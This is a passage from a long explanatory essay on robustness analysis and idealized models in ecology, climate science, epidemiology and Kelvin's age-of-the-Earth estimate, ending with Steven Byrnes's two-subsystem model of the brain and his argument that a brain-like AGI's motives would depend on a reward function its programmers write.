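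Weisberg's earlier version still holds, because it applies only if the number of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and the number of prey mostly on the death rate of the predators. When crowding is strong, the number of prey depends mostly on crowding, so the theorem doesn't apply. But to check this condition in a real sea, a biologist would need to know most of what she needs to calculate the poison's effect directly.

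Räz had already called the 2008 wording incorrect for a different reason. Prey in a small population may breed faster per head as they become more numerous, and poison can then raise the equilibrium ratio of predators to prey. Such an equilibrium seems to be unstable, at least for small doses, although Räz says it can be stable. The ratio can rise only if the prey's growth rate increases by a larger percentage than each predator's catch rate, and Räz's own condition for stability rules this out. The populations would move away from such an equilibrium, so its ratio would be a poor guide to their actual numbers.

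A related problem affects Weisberg's model of predators with limited appetites, in which populations can keep cycling. In Volterra's equations, the average populations match the equilibrium, but Räz points out that nobody has shown this for Weisberg's model. Without that proof, it isn't clear that the principle holds there for the population sizes an ecologist would observe.

### Whether agreement is evidence

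Orzack and Sober mainly objected to treating agreement among models as evidence. They accepted that if a modeller knows at least one of her models is true, anything that all of them imply must also be true. But if she knows they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, they argued that the models' agreement gives no support to the shared result. Modellers use robustness analysis precisely when all their models are idealized, so it would seem to be useless in the cases where they need it. Orzack and Sober suspected Levins of offering a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

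Levins answered that ecologists rely on observation twice, first when they choose the common assumptions and plausible variations on them, and again when they test the predictions. Weisberg answered that robustness analysis finds robust theorems but doesn't confirm them. Their support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, the accumulated evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of system. For example, ecologists have long used pairs of linked equations to describe populations successfully. When they prove that one feature of such equations leads to another, they may therefore expect the same connection in any population the equations describe.

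This defends the conditional well, but Orzack and Sober were asking about the result itself. Weisberg accepts that biologists should ideally establish by observation that the common structure is present. He adds that when data are scarce, if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the structure, the real system very likely contains it too. That seems too generous. Modellers put the structure in all of the models, and they may have done so out of habit or to make the equations easier to solve.

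Houkes and Vaesen develop this criticism in *Robust!*, arguing that a robust result can be no more credible than the family of models that the modeller chose to examine. Agreement among any number of models of weights and springs on a frictionless table can't show that a real table has no friction. They would therefore restrict every robust theorem to the systems that the chosen family represents.

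Their main example is the spread of new technologies. Some researchers treat old and new products, such as fountain pens and ballpoints, as competing species, and describe them with relatives of the Lotka–Volterra equations. In 1995 Pier Paolo Saviotti and G. S. Mani ran such simulations and found, over a range of values, that where competition is strong, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. But in other models, technologies spread because people copy one another or because old equipment wears out. An economist who saw products disappearing quickly couldn't infer from the simulations that competition was the cause, because Saviotti and Mani had built competition into them.

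Lehtinen reports in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in 2025 to argue that existing defences of robustness rely on learning from tautologies. It is a truth of logic or mathematics that a result follows from certain assumptions. A perfect reasoner would already know it, so it could not change how probable she thought anything was.

Lehtinen accepts that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from robustness analysis, but points out that modellers aren't perfect reasoners. An ecologist may reasonably suspect that the Volterra principle depends on the false assumption that prey can't hide. If she then derives the principle for prey that can hide, she should drop that suspicion and become more confident that the common structure is responsible. The more seriously she suspected the assumption, the more she learns from removing it, and she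 learns almost nothing if nobody thought it mattered.

This answers the argument about tautologies, but Lehtinen's conclusion is modest. The ecologist has become more confident that the result follows from the common structure, which Lehtinen calls non-empirical confirmation because it involves no new observation. The ecologist may still be far from having good reason to believe that real prey will increase.

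### How evidence for one result can support another

Lehtinen thinks that robustness can also affect how far existing observations support a result. It does so through indirect confirmation, in which evidence supports a claim that doesn't imply that evidence. Lehtinen's earlier paper *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* illustrates this with continental drift. If continents move, then a given piece of land has had different climates at different times. Old lava should also line up with where the magnetic poles were, relative to the land, when it cooled, rather than where they are now. Geologists found streaks in the lava of the ocean floor that pointed in different directions depending on its age. This was evidence for drift, and so it also supported the claim about past climates, although that claim implies nothing about lava.

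A model complicates such reasoning because it contains many assumptions, some of them known to be false. Suppose a climate model correctly reproduces past temperatures and predicts future warming. Its success with the past supports the prediction only if both results depend on the same assumptions.

*Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (Lehtinen, 2016) explains how comparing models can help show whether a model's error about one thing undermines its prediction about another. In a simplified example, one climate model gets past temperatures right but melts the Arctic's summer sea ice too slowly, which could be a reason to doubt its prediction of warming. Modellers then derive both the past temperatures and the warming from other models, which treat ice and clouds differently but contain the same greenhouse effect. This makes it more likely that the greenhouse effect produces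 both temperature results and that the ice error has another source. The old temperature records now support the prediction more strongly, and the ice records count less against it.

However, modellers should trust the prediction of warming less if they found that it depended on the assumptions behind the mistake about ice and that the successful results did not. So discovering that a result is robust may strengthen the case for it, weaken that case or leave it unchanged, depending on what else the modellers know. Lehtinen suggests that this is partly why philosophers who studied different cases came to different conclusions.

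Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, makes the fullest argument from actual climate science. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared 58 simulations of the twentieth century by 14 models. The models differ in how they treat clouds, oceans and other things, but all include greenhouse gases as a cause of warming, and all show global temperatures rising late in the century. Lloyd argues that three things together support the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming: the models' agreement, their match with observed temperatures, and the separate evidence for many of the assumptions on which they differ.

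Her argument seems sound, and it avoids Orzack and Sober's objection because it relies on measurements at several points. But agreement among the models is probably not the strongest part of the case. Climate scientists also run their models without the added carbon dioxide, and Lehtinen notes that the models then typically fail to produce the observed warming of about 1°C. That failure is better evidence that the gas matters than another successful run with the gas included, because a model that includes it might have warmed for some other reason.

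### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, looks at what each new model or experiment adds. His main example begins in 1827, when the Scottish botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water under his microscope. Brown first suspected the unusual shape of the pollen he was using, but the pollen of other plants moved in the same way. He then tried particles that had never been alive, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too, so the cause could not be a vital force. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the remaining explanation was that the liquid's molecules were knocking the particles about, an account that Albert Einstein worked out and the French physicist Jean Perrin defended.

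Many of these experiments differed very little, but Schupbach argues that they didn't need to differ more, as long as each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new test is useful if the favoured explanation predicts the same result again and a rival predicts a different one.

He applies this to models as well. When Weisberg added a limit on the prey's growth to Volterra's equations, poison still favoured the prey. This rules out the explanation that the effect occurs only because nothing limits the prey's growth. The cycles did vanish, so they depended on unlimited growth.

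This account describes well what modellers do and gives them a practical test of whether another model is worth building. Lehtinen objects to the mathematics that Schupbach adds to it. Schupbach's proof that robustness provides confirmation assumes that the modeller is almost certain, before deriving the result again, that she will succeed. A modeller that certain already thinks the changed assumption makes no difference, so she has little to learn. The objection weakens the proof more than it weakens the idea of eliminating rivals, which doesn't require the modeller to be almost certain.

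A bigger difficulty is that experiments and models rule out different things. Brown's experiments ruled out explanations of how real particles move, whereas Weisberg's ceiling ruled out an explanation of how some equations behave. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when philosophers extend it to models, and Harris has argued before that a result's robustness among models doesn't by itself justify applying it to the world. An ecologist who has ruled out every artefact she can think of has shown that the effect of poison comes from how predators and prey interact in her equations, but she still has to find out whether the animals interact that way.

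### Models that share a false assumption

Levins spoke of independent lies, and a calculation shows why independence would be valuable. Suppose that three models each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about some result. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent. The philosopher William Wimsatt used this reasoning to argue that every additional independent method makes a shared result more reliable.

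Now suppose that the three models share one doubtful assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of misleading all of them. Each model's total risk of failing is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all three fail together is now slightly over 10 per cent. Adding a hundred models with the same assumption would not bring that chance below 10 per cent, because the models' agreement is no evidence that the assumption is sound.

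The poison calculations are an actual example. In both Volterra's original equations and the version with a ceiling, the prey rise from 25 to 35. Both leave out crowding among predators, and when it is included, the prey can decrease. The first two models therefore did not provide two independent reasons to expect more prey, though an ecologist who compared only those two might have concluded that the increase was robust. Schupbach mentions other assumptions that many predator–prey models share, such as that prey cannot take cover or learn.

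The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with climate models. Lloyd acknowledges that many of them are variants of one another, and that scientists collected whatever models were available rather than designing a set to cover the possibilities. Fourteen models may therefore provide far fewer than fourteen separate tests.

Complete independence is impossible, as Orzack and Sober noticed. Robustness analysis requires the models to share a common structure, so learning that one yields a result makes it more likely that the next will. Some defenders of the method ask only that the false assumptions be independent of one another, but Harris argues that even this condition is not credible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to her, accepts the criticism but distinguishes a small gain in confidence from high confidence. A modeller can gain a little confidence by showing that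 the result doesn't depend on one suspect assumption, even if others remain, but high confidence requires showing that it doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

That is a demanding standard, and few sets of models outside physics are likely to meet it. It is also misleading if it suggests collecting more models of the same kind. A modeller does better to ask which false assumption all her models share and then build one without it. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, point out that modellers can learn something even when a result is not robust. When the increase in prey disappeared from the model with crowding, the equations also showed what the outcome depends on. To find out whether culling both species will leave more prey, a biologist should measure how strongly crowding raises the predators' death rate and compare it with how easily they catch their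 prey.

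## How one false assumption can be harmless for one conclusion and ruin another

An ecologist who ignores crowding among predators can still correctly conclude that poison lowers the ratio of predators to prey, but may be wrong about whether prey numbers rise. Whether an idealization is harmless therefore depends on the conclusion the modeller wants to draw.

Conclusions also differ in how much they claim. A modeller may conclude that an effect exists, that it rises or falls when something else changes, or that it has a certain size. Conclusions about size usually require the most accurate model, since almost any error shifts a model's numbers a little, while few errors reverse a trend or remove an effect. But a model that gets a size right can still get a trend wrong. The simple pendulum formula gives an almost perfect period for narrow swings, yet it implies that the period stays the same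 as the swing widens, when in fact it gets longer.

### Herd immunity in a population that mixes unevenly

Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for the average number of people whom a typical infected person infects early in an outbreak, when nobody is immune. The simplest epidemic model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share $v$ of the population is immune, each infected person then infects only $(1-v)R_0$ others. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, which means that

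$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. For an $R_0$ of 2.5, a plausible value for Covid-19 in early 2020, it is 60 per cent.

People mix unevenly. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, kept $R_0$ at 2.5 but divided the population into six age groups, with contact rates from a study of social contacts. They also varied activity within each age group, giving a quarter of its members half the usual number of contacts and another quarter twice the usual number. In their model, preventive measures reduce all contacts in the same proportion during a first wave and then end. To prevent a second wave, the first had to infect at least 43 per cent of the population. With the age groups alone the figure was 55.8 per cent, and with the activity levels alone it was 46.3 per cent.

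The version with activity levels alone shows why the threshold falls. Someone with twice the usual contacts is twice as likely to catch the disease and passes it to twice as many people, so they contribute four times as much to its spread. The most active quarter of the population accounts for 64 per cent of the spread, the middle half for 32 per cent and the least active quarter for 4 per cent. When the population reaches the threshold, 70 per cent of the most active people have had the disease, compared with 45 per cent of the middle group and 26 per cent of the least active. The people who have had the disease make up only 46 per cent of the population but account for 60 per cent of the spread, which is the share that immunity has to block. If everyone mixed equally, blocking that share would require 60 per cent of the population to be immune.

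The same false assumption is harmless if people become immune through random vaccination. *Key Questions for Modelling COVID-19 Exit Strategies* (2020) points out that the formula $1 - 1/R_0$ assumes random vaccination. Vaccinating 60 per cent of people at random protects about 60 per cent of every group, and so blocks 60 per cent of the spread however unevenly people mix. If doctors could find the most active people and vaccinate only them, vaccinating 23 per cent of the population would be enough in this model.

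| Conclusion when $R_0$ is 2.5 | Everyone mixes equally | Three activity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Enough immunity prevents an outbreak | Yes | Yes |
| Share to vaccinate at random | 60% | 60% |
| Share infected when the population reaches herd immunity | 60% | 46% |
| Share infected by the end if nobody takes precautions | 89% | 75% |

The last row is higher than the one above it because an epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold. People who are infectious at that point still infect others, though fewer than one each on average. So even in the simplest model, 60 per cent is not a forecast of the final total. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*, calculate this gap and conclude that limiting the spread is worthwhile even for a country that plans to reach herd immunity through infection.

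Britton and colleagues offer 43 per cent as an illustration, not a best estimate, and call their choice of activity levels very arbitrary. They are more confident about the direction of the change. They expect most other differences between people, such as household size or living in a city, to lower the threshold further, though they are unsure about the effect of closing schools and workplaces. So in 2020 there were fairly good grounds for thinking that infection would produce herd immunity before 60 per cent of people had caught the disease, but only weak grounds for any particular lower figure. Both models also assume that people who recover stay immune. If immunity fades, a population can fall back below the threshold, so neither model could show that the disease would not return.

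### Kelvin's age of the Earth

A much older calculation was wrong by a far larger factor. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from the rate at which rock gets hotter with depth. He assumed that the Earth had once been solid rock at a uniform high temperature, that its surface had then cooled suddenly, and that it had been losing heat by conduction ever since.

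Let $v$ be the temperature at depth $x$, measured from that of the surface, and let $T$ be its starting value. Conduction in a solid obeys the equation that the French mathematician Joseph Fourier published in 1822:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly changes in temperature spread through the rock. For Kelvin's starting conditions the solution is

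$$v = \frac{2T}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_0^{x/2\sqrt{\kappa t}} e^{-z^2}\,dz .$$

At the surface the temperature therefore rises with depth at the rate $G = T/\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}$. This gradient gets smaller as the cold outer layer thickens, so a measurement of it gives the time since cooling began:

$$t = \frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

With $T$ = 3,900 °C, $\kappa$ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s and $G$ = 0.0365 °C per metre, the answer is 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 96 million years. Kelvin worked in feet and degrees Fahrenheit, and *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* gives 98 million. He set limits of 20 million and 400 million years to allow for uncertainty about the properties of rock. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, 47 times the 96-million-year estimate and 11 times his upper limit.

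Kelvin knew that several of his assumptions were false, and he checked how much they mattered. His formula treats the Earth's surface as flat, with infinitely deep rock beneath it. He showed that even after a billion years the cooling would hardly be noticeable below 568 miles, so the planet's curvature would make little difference. He also answered the objection that nothing in nature could cool the whole surface instantly. Molten rock in the open air forms a crust that people can walk on within a few weeks at most, which is close enough to instant over millions of years.

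Kelvin didn't know that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, but this barely affected his estimate of the Earth's age, as the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter show in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007). Many people wrongly think it explains his error. Radioactive elements supply about half of the heat now leaving the planet, but they lie throughout the mantle, the 2,900 kilometres of rock above the core. In a rigid Earth, conduction would bring out heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres in 100 million years. That layer holds about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. If the radioactive elements were spread evenly, those in the layer would supply about a fortieth of the heat at the surface, and including that heat would lengthen Kelvin's estimate by about 5 per cent.

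Kelvin's assumption that there was no unknown source of heat did ruin another of his conclusions. The gravitational energy released when the Sun formed seemed to be the only plausible source of its energy, so he calculated that it could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The Sun actually gets its energy from nuclear fusion.

### Why a rigid interior looked safe

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the real mistake in 1894 and published it in 1895. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions instead. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth's interior was rigid, so heat could move through it only by conduction. If hot rock can flow, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards much faster. The cold outer layer then stops thickening, and the temperature gradient at the surface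 stays high for far longer.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a solid lid of thickness $L$ covers a perfectly stirred interior, and that the Earth's radius is $R$. The interior loses heat only through the lid, so the gradient falls according to

$$G = \frac{T}{L}\,e^{-3\kappa t/RL} .$$

With a lid 50 kilometres thick and Kelvin's values for $T$ and $\kappa$, the gradient takes about 2.1 billion years to fall to the measured figure. Perry's own calculation allowed ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years, and England and colleagues report that full computer models of the mantle support his reasoning. Perry had shown that the gradient didn't rule out an age of billions of years, though he hadn't measured the Earth's age.

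Kelvin had evidence for a rigid interior. The Moon and Sun pull on the solid Earth as well as on the oceans, and he concluded from the tides that the Earth was more rigid than glass and probably more rigid than steel. He also relied on experiments in which molten granite and slate shrank by about 20 per cent as they solidified. He inferred that any early crust would have been denser than the liquid beneath it and would have sunk, until the planet was solid nearly all the way through.

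But tidal forces rise and fall within hours, whereas Kelvin's cooling calculation needed the rock to stay still for a hundred million years. Rock that creeps by one millimetre a year moves 100 kilometres in that time, about as far as heat travels by conduction over the same period. No study of the tides could have detected such a slow movement. The success of the rigid-interior assumption in explaining tides therefore gave Kelvin no reason to trust it for conclusions about cooling.

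Perry tried to explain this with one of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations, in which a layer of cobbler's wax seems solid, but bullets sink and corks rise through it within a year. In his answer, which survives in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin concentrated on another of Perry's suggestions, that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and cited experiments against it. He didn't mention flowing rock. He also accepted newer measurements showing that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed. Since the age depends on the square of $T$, this shortened it drastically, and after allowing for the effect of pressure he settled on about 24 million years. The better data made his estimate less accurate because his formula still assumed a rigid interior.

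Estimates of the Sun's age seemed to confirm the new figure. The American geologist Clarence King noted that 24 million years for the Earth agreed with 15 or 20 million for the Sun, and he thought this shifted the burden of proof to the geologists. Kelvin quoted him with approval. Both estimates were wrong, even though they agreed and rested on different false assumptions, as Levins advised for ecological models.

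Some of Kelvin's conclusions were still correct. Many geologists had placed no limit on the Earth's age, but he was right that a planet losing heat cannot have stayed the same for ever. That follows from the conservation of energy, whether or not the interior is rigid. He was also right that the gradient falls with time, as it does in Perry's formula too. Geophysicists still use Kelvin's solution for the ocean floor, which forms at volcanic ridges and cools as it moves away from them. The formula accounts for the main features of this cooling, but it fails close to the ridges, where sea water circulating through the rock carries off heat, and for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years.

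### Friedman and his critics

Kelvin's mistake is awkward for a well-known defence of false assumptions. The economist Milton Friedman (1953) argued that criticizing a theory's assumptions is largely beside the point unless the critic can show that different assumptions predict better. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes his most famous statement of the view: "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Friedman joked that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the traders' eye colour. He thought costs belong in the theory and eye colour doesn't, and that economists can find this out only by seeing which improves their predictions.

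Friedman came close to the view that an assumption is harmless only for a given conclusion. "Everything depends on the problem", he wrote, and an economist may treat the same firm as a perfect competitor in one problem and as a monopolist in another. But he made successful prediction the only test, and in 1895 nobody had a reliable way to check Kelvin's figure. The model's agreement with the measured gradient was no evidence either, because Kelvin had used the gradient to calculate the age. Perry could find the mistake only by asking whether an assumption was true enough for the conclusion that depended on it, which Friedman discouraged.

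Musgrave (1981), in *‘UNREAL ASSUMPTIONS’ IN ECONOMIC THEORY*, replied that Friedman had confused three different claims. An economist who assumes a closed economy might mean that foreign trade has a negligible effect, that the theory applies only where there is no foreign trade, or that the assumption is just a first step. The assumption of equal mixing can also be read in these three ways. If it means that differences in mixing have a negligible effect on the threshold, it is true when immunity comes from random vaccination but false when it comes from infection. If it limits where the model applies, it may be correct, but then the model doesn't apply to a city where people mix unevenly. If it is only a first step, nobody should yet use the 60 per cent figure to decide when to end a lockdown.

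Musgrave also suspected that theorists shift from one claim to the next when criticized, without anyone noticing. An epidemiologist might first say that differences in mixing don't matter, then that the model only describes evenly mixed populations, and finally that it is a starting point. The formula wouldn't change, so her readers might keep quoting the 60 per cent figure after she had given up her reason for believing it.

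Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, accepts Musgrave's reply except for first steps, and distinguishes more kinds of claim. For example, he separates the claim that a factor has no detectable effect from the claim that its effect is negligible. This distinction is useful in Kelvin's case, because mantle flow had no effect that Kelvin could detect in the tides but an enormous effect on the Earth's cooling. Mäki also adds a claim of joint negligibility, which concerns several factors taken together.

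Friedman compared the assumption that firms maximize their profits to the assumption that a falling body is in a vacuum. Mäki objects that the vacuum corresponds to the absence of a firm's other motives, while the desire for profit corresponds to gravity, the force the theory is about. A physicist can defend the vacuum assumption by showing that air resistance is small for a cannonball, though not for a feather. Showing that a firm's other motives are weak can't justify the claim that it maximizes profits, because it may still fail to find the most profitable course. Still, Mäki doesn't think Friedman was simply indifferent to truth. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* he describes Friedman's essay as a mixture of inconsistent ideas from which readers can put together several different positions.

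### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who has written extensively about climate models, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and should treat its adequacy as a hypothesis that needs evidence. The purpose may be to predict or explain something, or to rule something out. Whether a model is adequate can also depend on who is using it and in what circumstances.

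This standard keeps what was right in Friedman's view without making successful prediction the only evidence that a model is adequate. A scientist can also support that claim by calculating the effect of a false assumption, as Kelvin did for the Earth's curvature, or by showing that the effect cancels out, as it does in random vaccination. But the standard is strict only when the purpose is specific. Almost any model would be adequate for "understanding the epidemic." A health ministry could have used the equal-mixing model to decide how many people to vaccinate at random, provided it had a good estimate of $R_0$ and a vaccine that gave complete and lasting protection. It could not have relied on the model to decide how many people had to catch the disease before a lockdown could end.

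## The two-subsystem model of the brain and the conclusions drawn from it

Steven Byrnes built his model of the brain to work out where the motives of a certain kind of AI would come from, and how far its programmers could choose them. He calls this hypothetical AI brain-like AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can figure things out and get things done as flexibly as people can. A brain-like AGI would do so with the same main algorithmic ingredients as the brain, whether its builders copied them from neuroscience or reinvented them independently.

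Byrnes, originally a physicist, published the model in 2022 in a series of fifteen blog posts. He has revised the posts several times since, and describes the January 2026 changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He says little about how the brain's learning algorithms work in detail, because he thinks such details help make AI powerful but do little to make it safe. He would rather nobody worked them out until safety research is much further along.

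### Learning from scratch

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they do anything useful before they have learned. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he defines a system that learns from scratch as one whose outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Artificial neural networks usually start this way, with random connection strengths and meaningless outputs. A blank flash drive does too, since nobody can get information out of it before putting some in.

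This claim is narrower than the old idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. The genes can still specify the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes would still count the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as learning from scratch if it contained 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doubts that it does. On his hypothesis, the genes don't supply the cortex with ready-made knowledge, such as what a face looks like.

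The hypothesis also allows for plenty of instinctive behavior. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize a good song but not knowing how to sing one. It could learn by trial and error to sing the song that its brainstem rewards. We would rightly call that song innate, even though the bird learned it from scratch.

Not every change in the brain counts as learning from scratch. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won many fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. One value changes, but the rest of the circuit is innate and works from the start. A system that learns from scratch usually has a great many adjustable values and would probably learn more if it were bigger.

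He puts most of the brain in a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and the rest in a mostly innate steering subsystem.

| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex (including the hippocampus), striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Share of the human brain's volume | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Before any learning | Useless outputs | Working reflexes and drives |
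| What the genes specify | Learning rules, large-scale wiring, settings | Particular reactions to particular events |
| Where it processes vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |

Byrnes expects minor exceptions. He also notes that "useless at birth" is a simplification, because some learning may happen in the womb.

### How the steering subsystem works

The steering subsystem can produce some behaviour on its own. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead because a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse flee. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error might be killed the first time it failed to run.

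Byrnes thinks this reflex also explains why the brain processes vision in two places. The visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so depends on what each mouse has seen. The genome can't connect those neurons in advance to the circuit that makes the mouse run, so the reflex needs a detector that the genes can specify.

The steering subsystem's other task, which gives it its name, is to send training signals to the learning subsystem. The most important is reward, which makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever led to it. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses this to explain why humans and squirrels end up with such different skills, although their cortices learn in similar ways. Roughly, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, and a human's rewards it for gaining social status. Similarly, programmers can train one algorithm to play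 either chess or Go by changing the reward and the data.

Rewards also vary with the state of the body. When an animal is short of food, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces a feeling of hunger and begins to reward the cortex for getting food. These neurons also reduce growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes uses "innate drives" to mean the components of the brain's reward function, which is the rule that determines which events count as good or bad.

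### Thought Assessors

People also react strongly to things that no genome could anticipate. In an essay on Byrnes's work for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel ashamed, and part of that feeling would come from a negative reward. His steering subsystem contains no concept of a scientist, and his genome doesn't specify which cortical neurons will represent this one, so the brain needs some way to connect the learned concept to the innate reaction.

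Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, and he expects most of them to be in the striatum and neighbouring structures. Each assessor receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one particular output of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or crying. When the prediction is wrong, the actual output corrects it. Inputs that helped the prediction keep their influence, and the others lose it. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, each for a different output.

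Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes thinks that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the situation is serious. In a baby, tickling or a game of peekaboo can meet these conditions. Each time the baby laughs, the laughter assessor learns more about which patterns in the cortex come just before laughing. As the child grows up, these come to include patterns that represent social threats and awkward situations, so an adult can laugh at a joke about a tax inspection even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents tax. Marblestone adds that researchers have found laughter circuits of this kind by tickling rats.

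In Byrnes's account, the assessors also help make decisions. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan such as going to a café, and the assessors turn it into predictions. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with input from its own senses, such as pain or an empty stomach, and sends back a signal that scores the thought as good or bad overall. A thought with a good score persists and may lead to action. Otherwise another thought replaces it.

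One of the assessors predicts the overall score, and the steering subsystem often accepts that prediction but can also override it. Byrnes uses this to explain a result known as the Dead Sea salt experiment. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get an unpleasantly salty squirt in the mouth, and they shrank from the lever. Experimenters then made them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt again. If they had relied on a single learned estimate of the lever's value, it would still have been negative. On Byrnes's account, a separate assessor predicted the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem scores that prediction positively when a rat is short of salt.

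### The grounds for the model

If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, then other parts of the brain must produce any useful behavior in newborns. Byrnes cites research that supports this. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson reported growing evidence that newborns' perception and movement are controlled mainly by structures below the cortex. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.

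Byrnes admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. Even when a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds.

His next argument rests on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Different parts of an adult's cortex handle vision, language, movement and planning. Learning from scratch would explain how one algorithm can do all this, because engineers can train similar artificial networks to produce text, images or commands for a robot. Byrnes can't see how the cortex could be uniform if it didn't learn from scratch. As evidence of uniformity, he notes that the three-layered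 parts of the cortex change gradually into the six-layered parts, which he would not expect if they ran unrelated algorithms. He accepts that regions differ in their wiring and settings, and that neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

He also argues from wiring that seems random on a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion small neurons called granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They mix incoming signals in many combinations and pass the results on. Byrnes thinks each cell receives a random selection of nearby inputs. If so, the neurons further along can't use the results until they have learned what the combinations mean. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while just one bit per granule cell would take more than six gigabytes. So the genome can't list the connections one by one, though it could still contain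 a compact rule that generates them. More direct evidence comes from fruit flies, because genetically identical flies have different connections in the corresponding part of their brains.

Byrnes believes the hypothesis mainly because he has assumed it for years while trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour, and has kept finding explanations that satisfy him. He expected a false assumption to lead him quickly to a dead end. Other researchers are divided. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable ally and Steven Pinker, who thinks evolution has equipped the mind with specialized modules, as a probable opponent.

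Marblestone supports the model and adds evidence from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the model is right, because a learning subsystem needs only a fairly generic structure and a way of learning, whereas a steering subsystem needs separate innate machinery for each of a species' many reactions.

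He also sees signs of complex training signals in other animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and each kind signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an adult tutor. Marblestone had reason to find the model attractive, since he proposed in 2016 that evolution has given the brain many specialized training signals. He still describes the details of Byrnes's theory as far from validated, and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

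### Conclusion 1: its motives will depend on a reward function that someone writes

Byrnes draws four main conclusions about brain-like AGI from this model. He argues for them over several posts and not in numbered steps, but each rests on a few premises. For the first they are:

- 1a. All human motives come, directly or indirectly, from the reward function in the steering subsystem.
- 1b. A brain-like AGI would learn from rewards in the same general way.
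- 1c. Its programmers would supply the reward function, as evolution did for us.

Therefore, the motives of a brain-like AGI will depend on the reward function its programmers write. Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code "in which they can put whatever they want".

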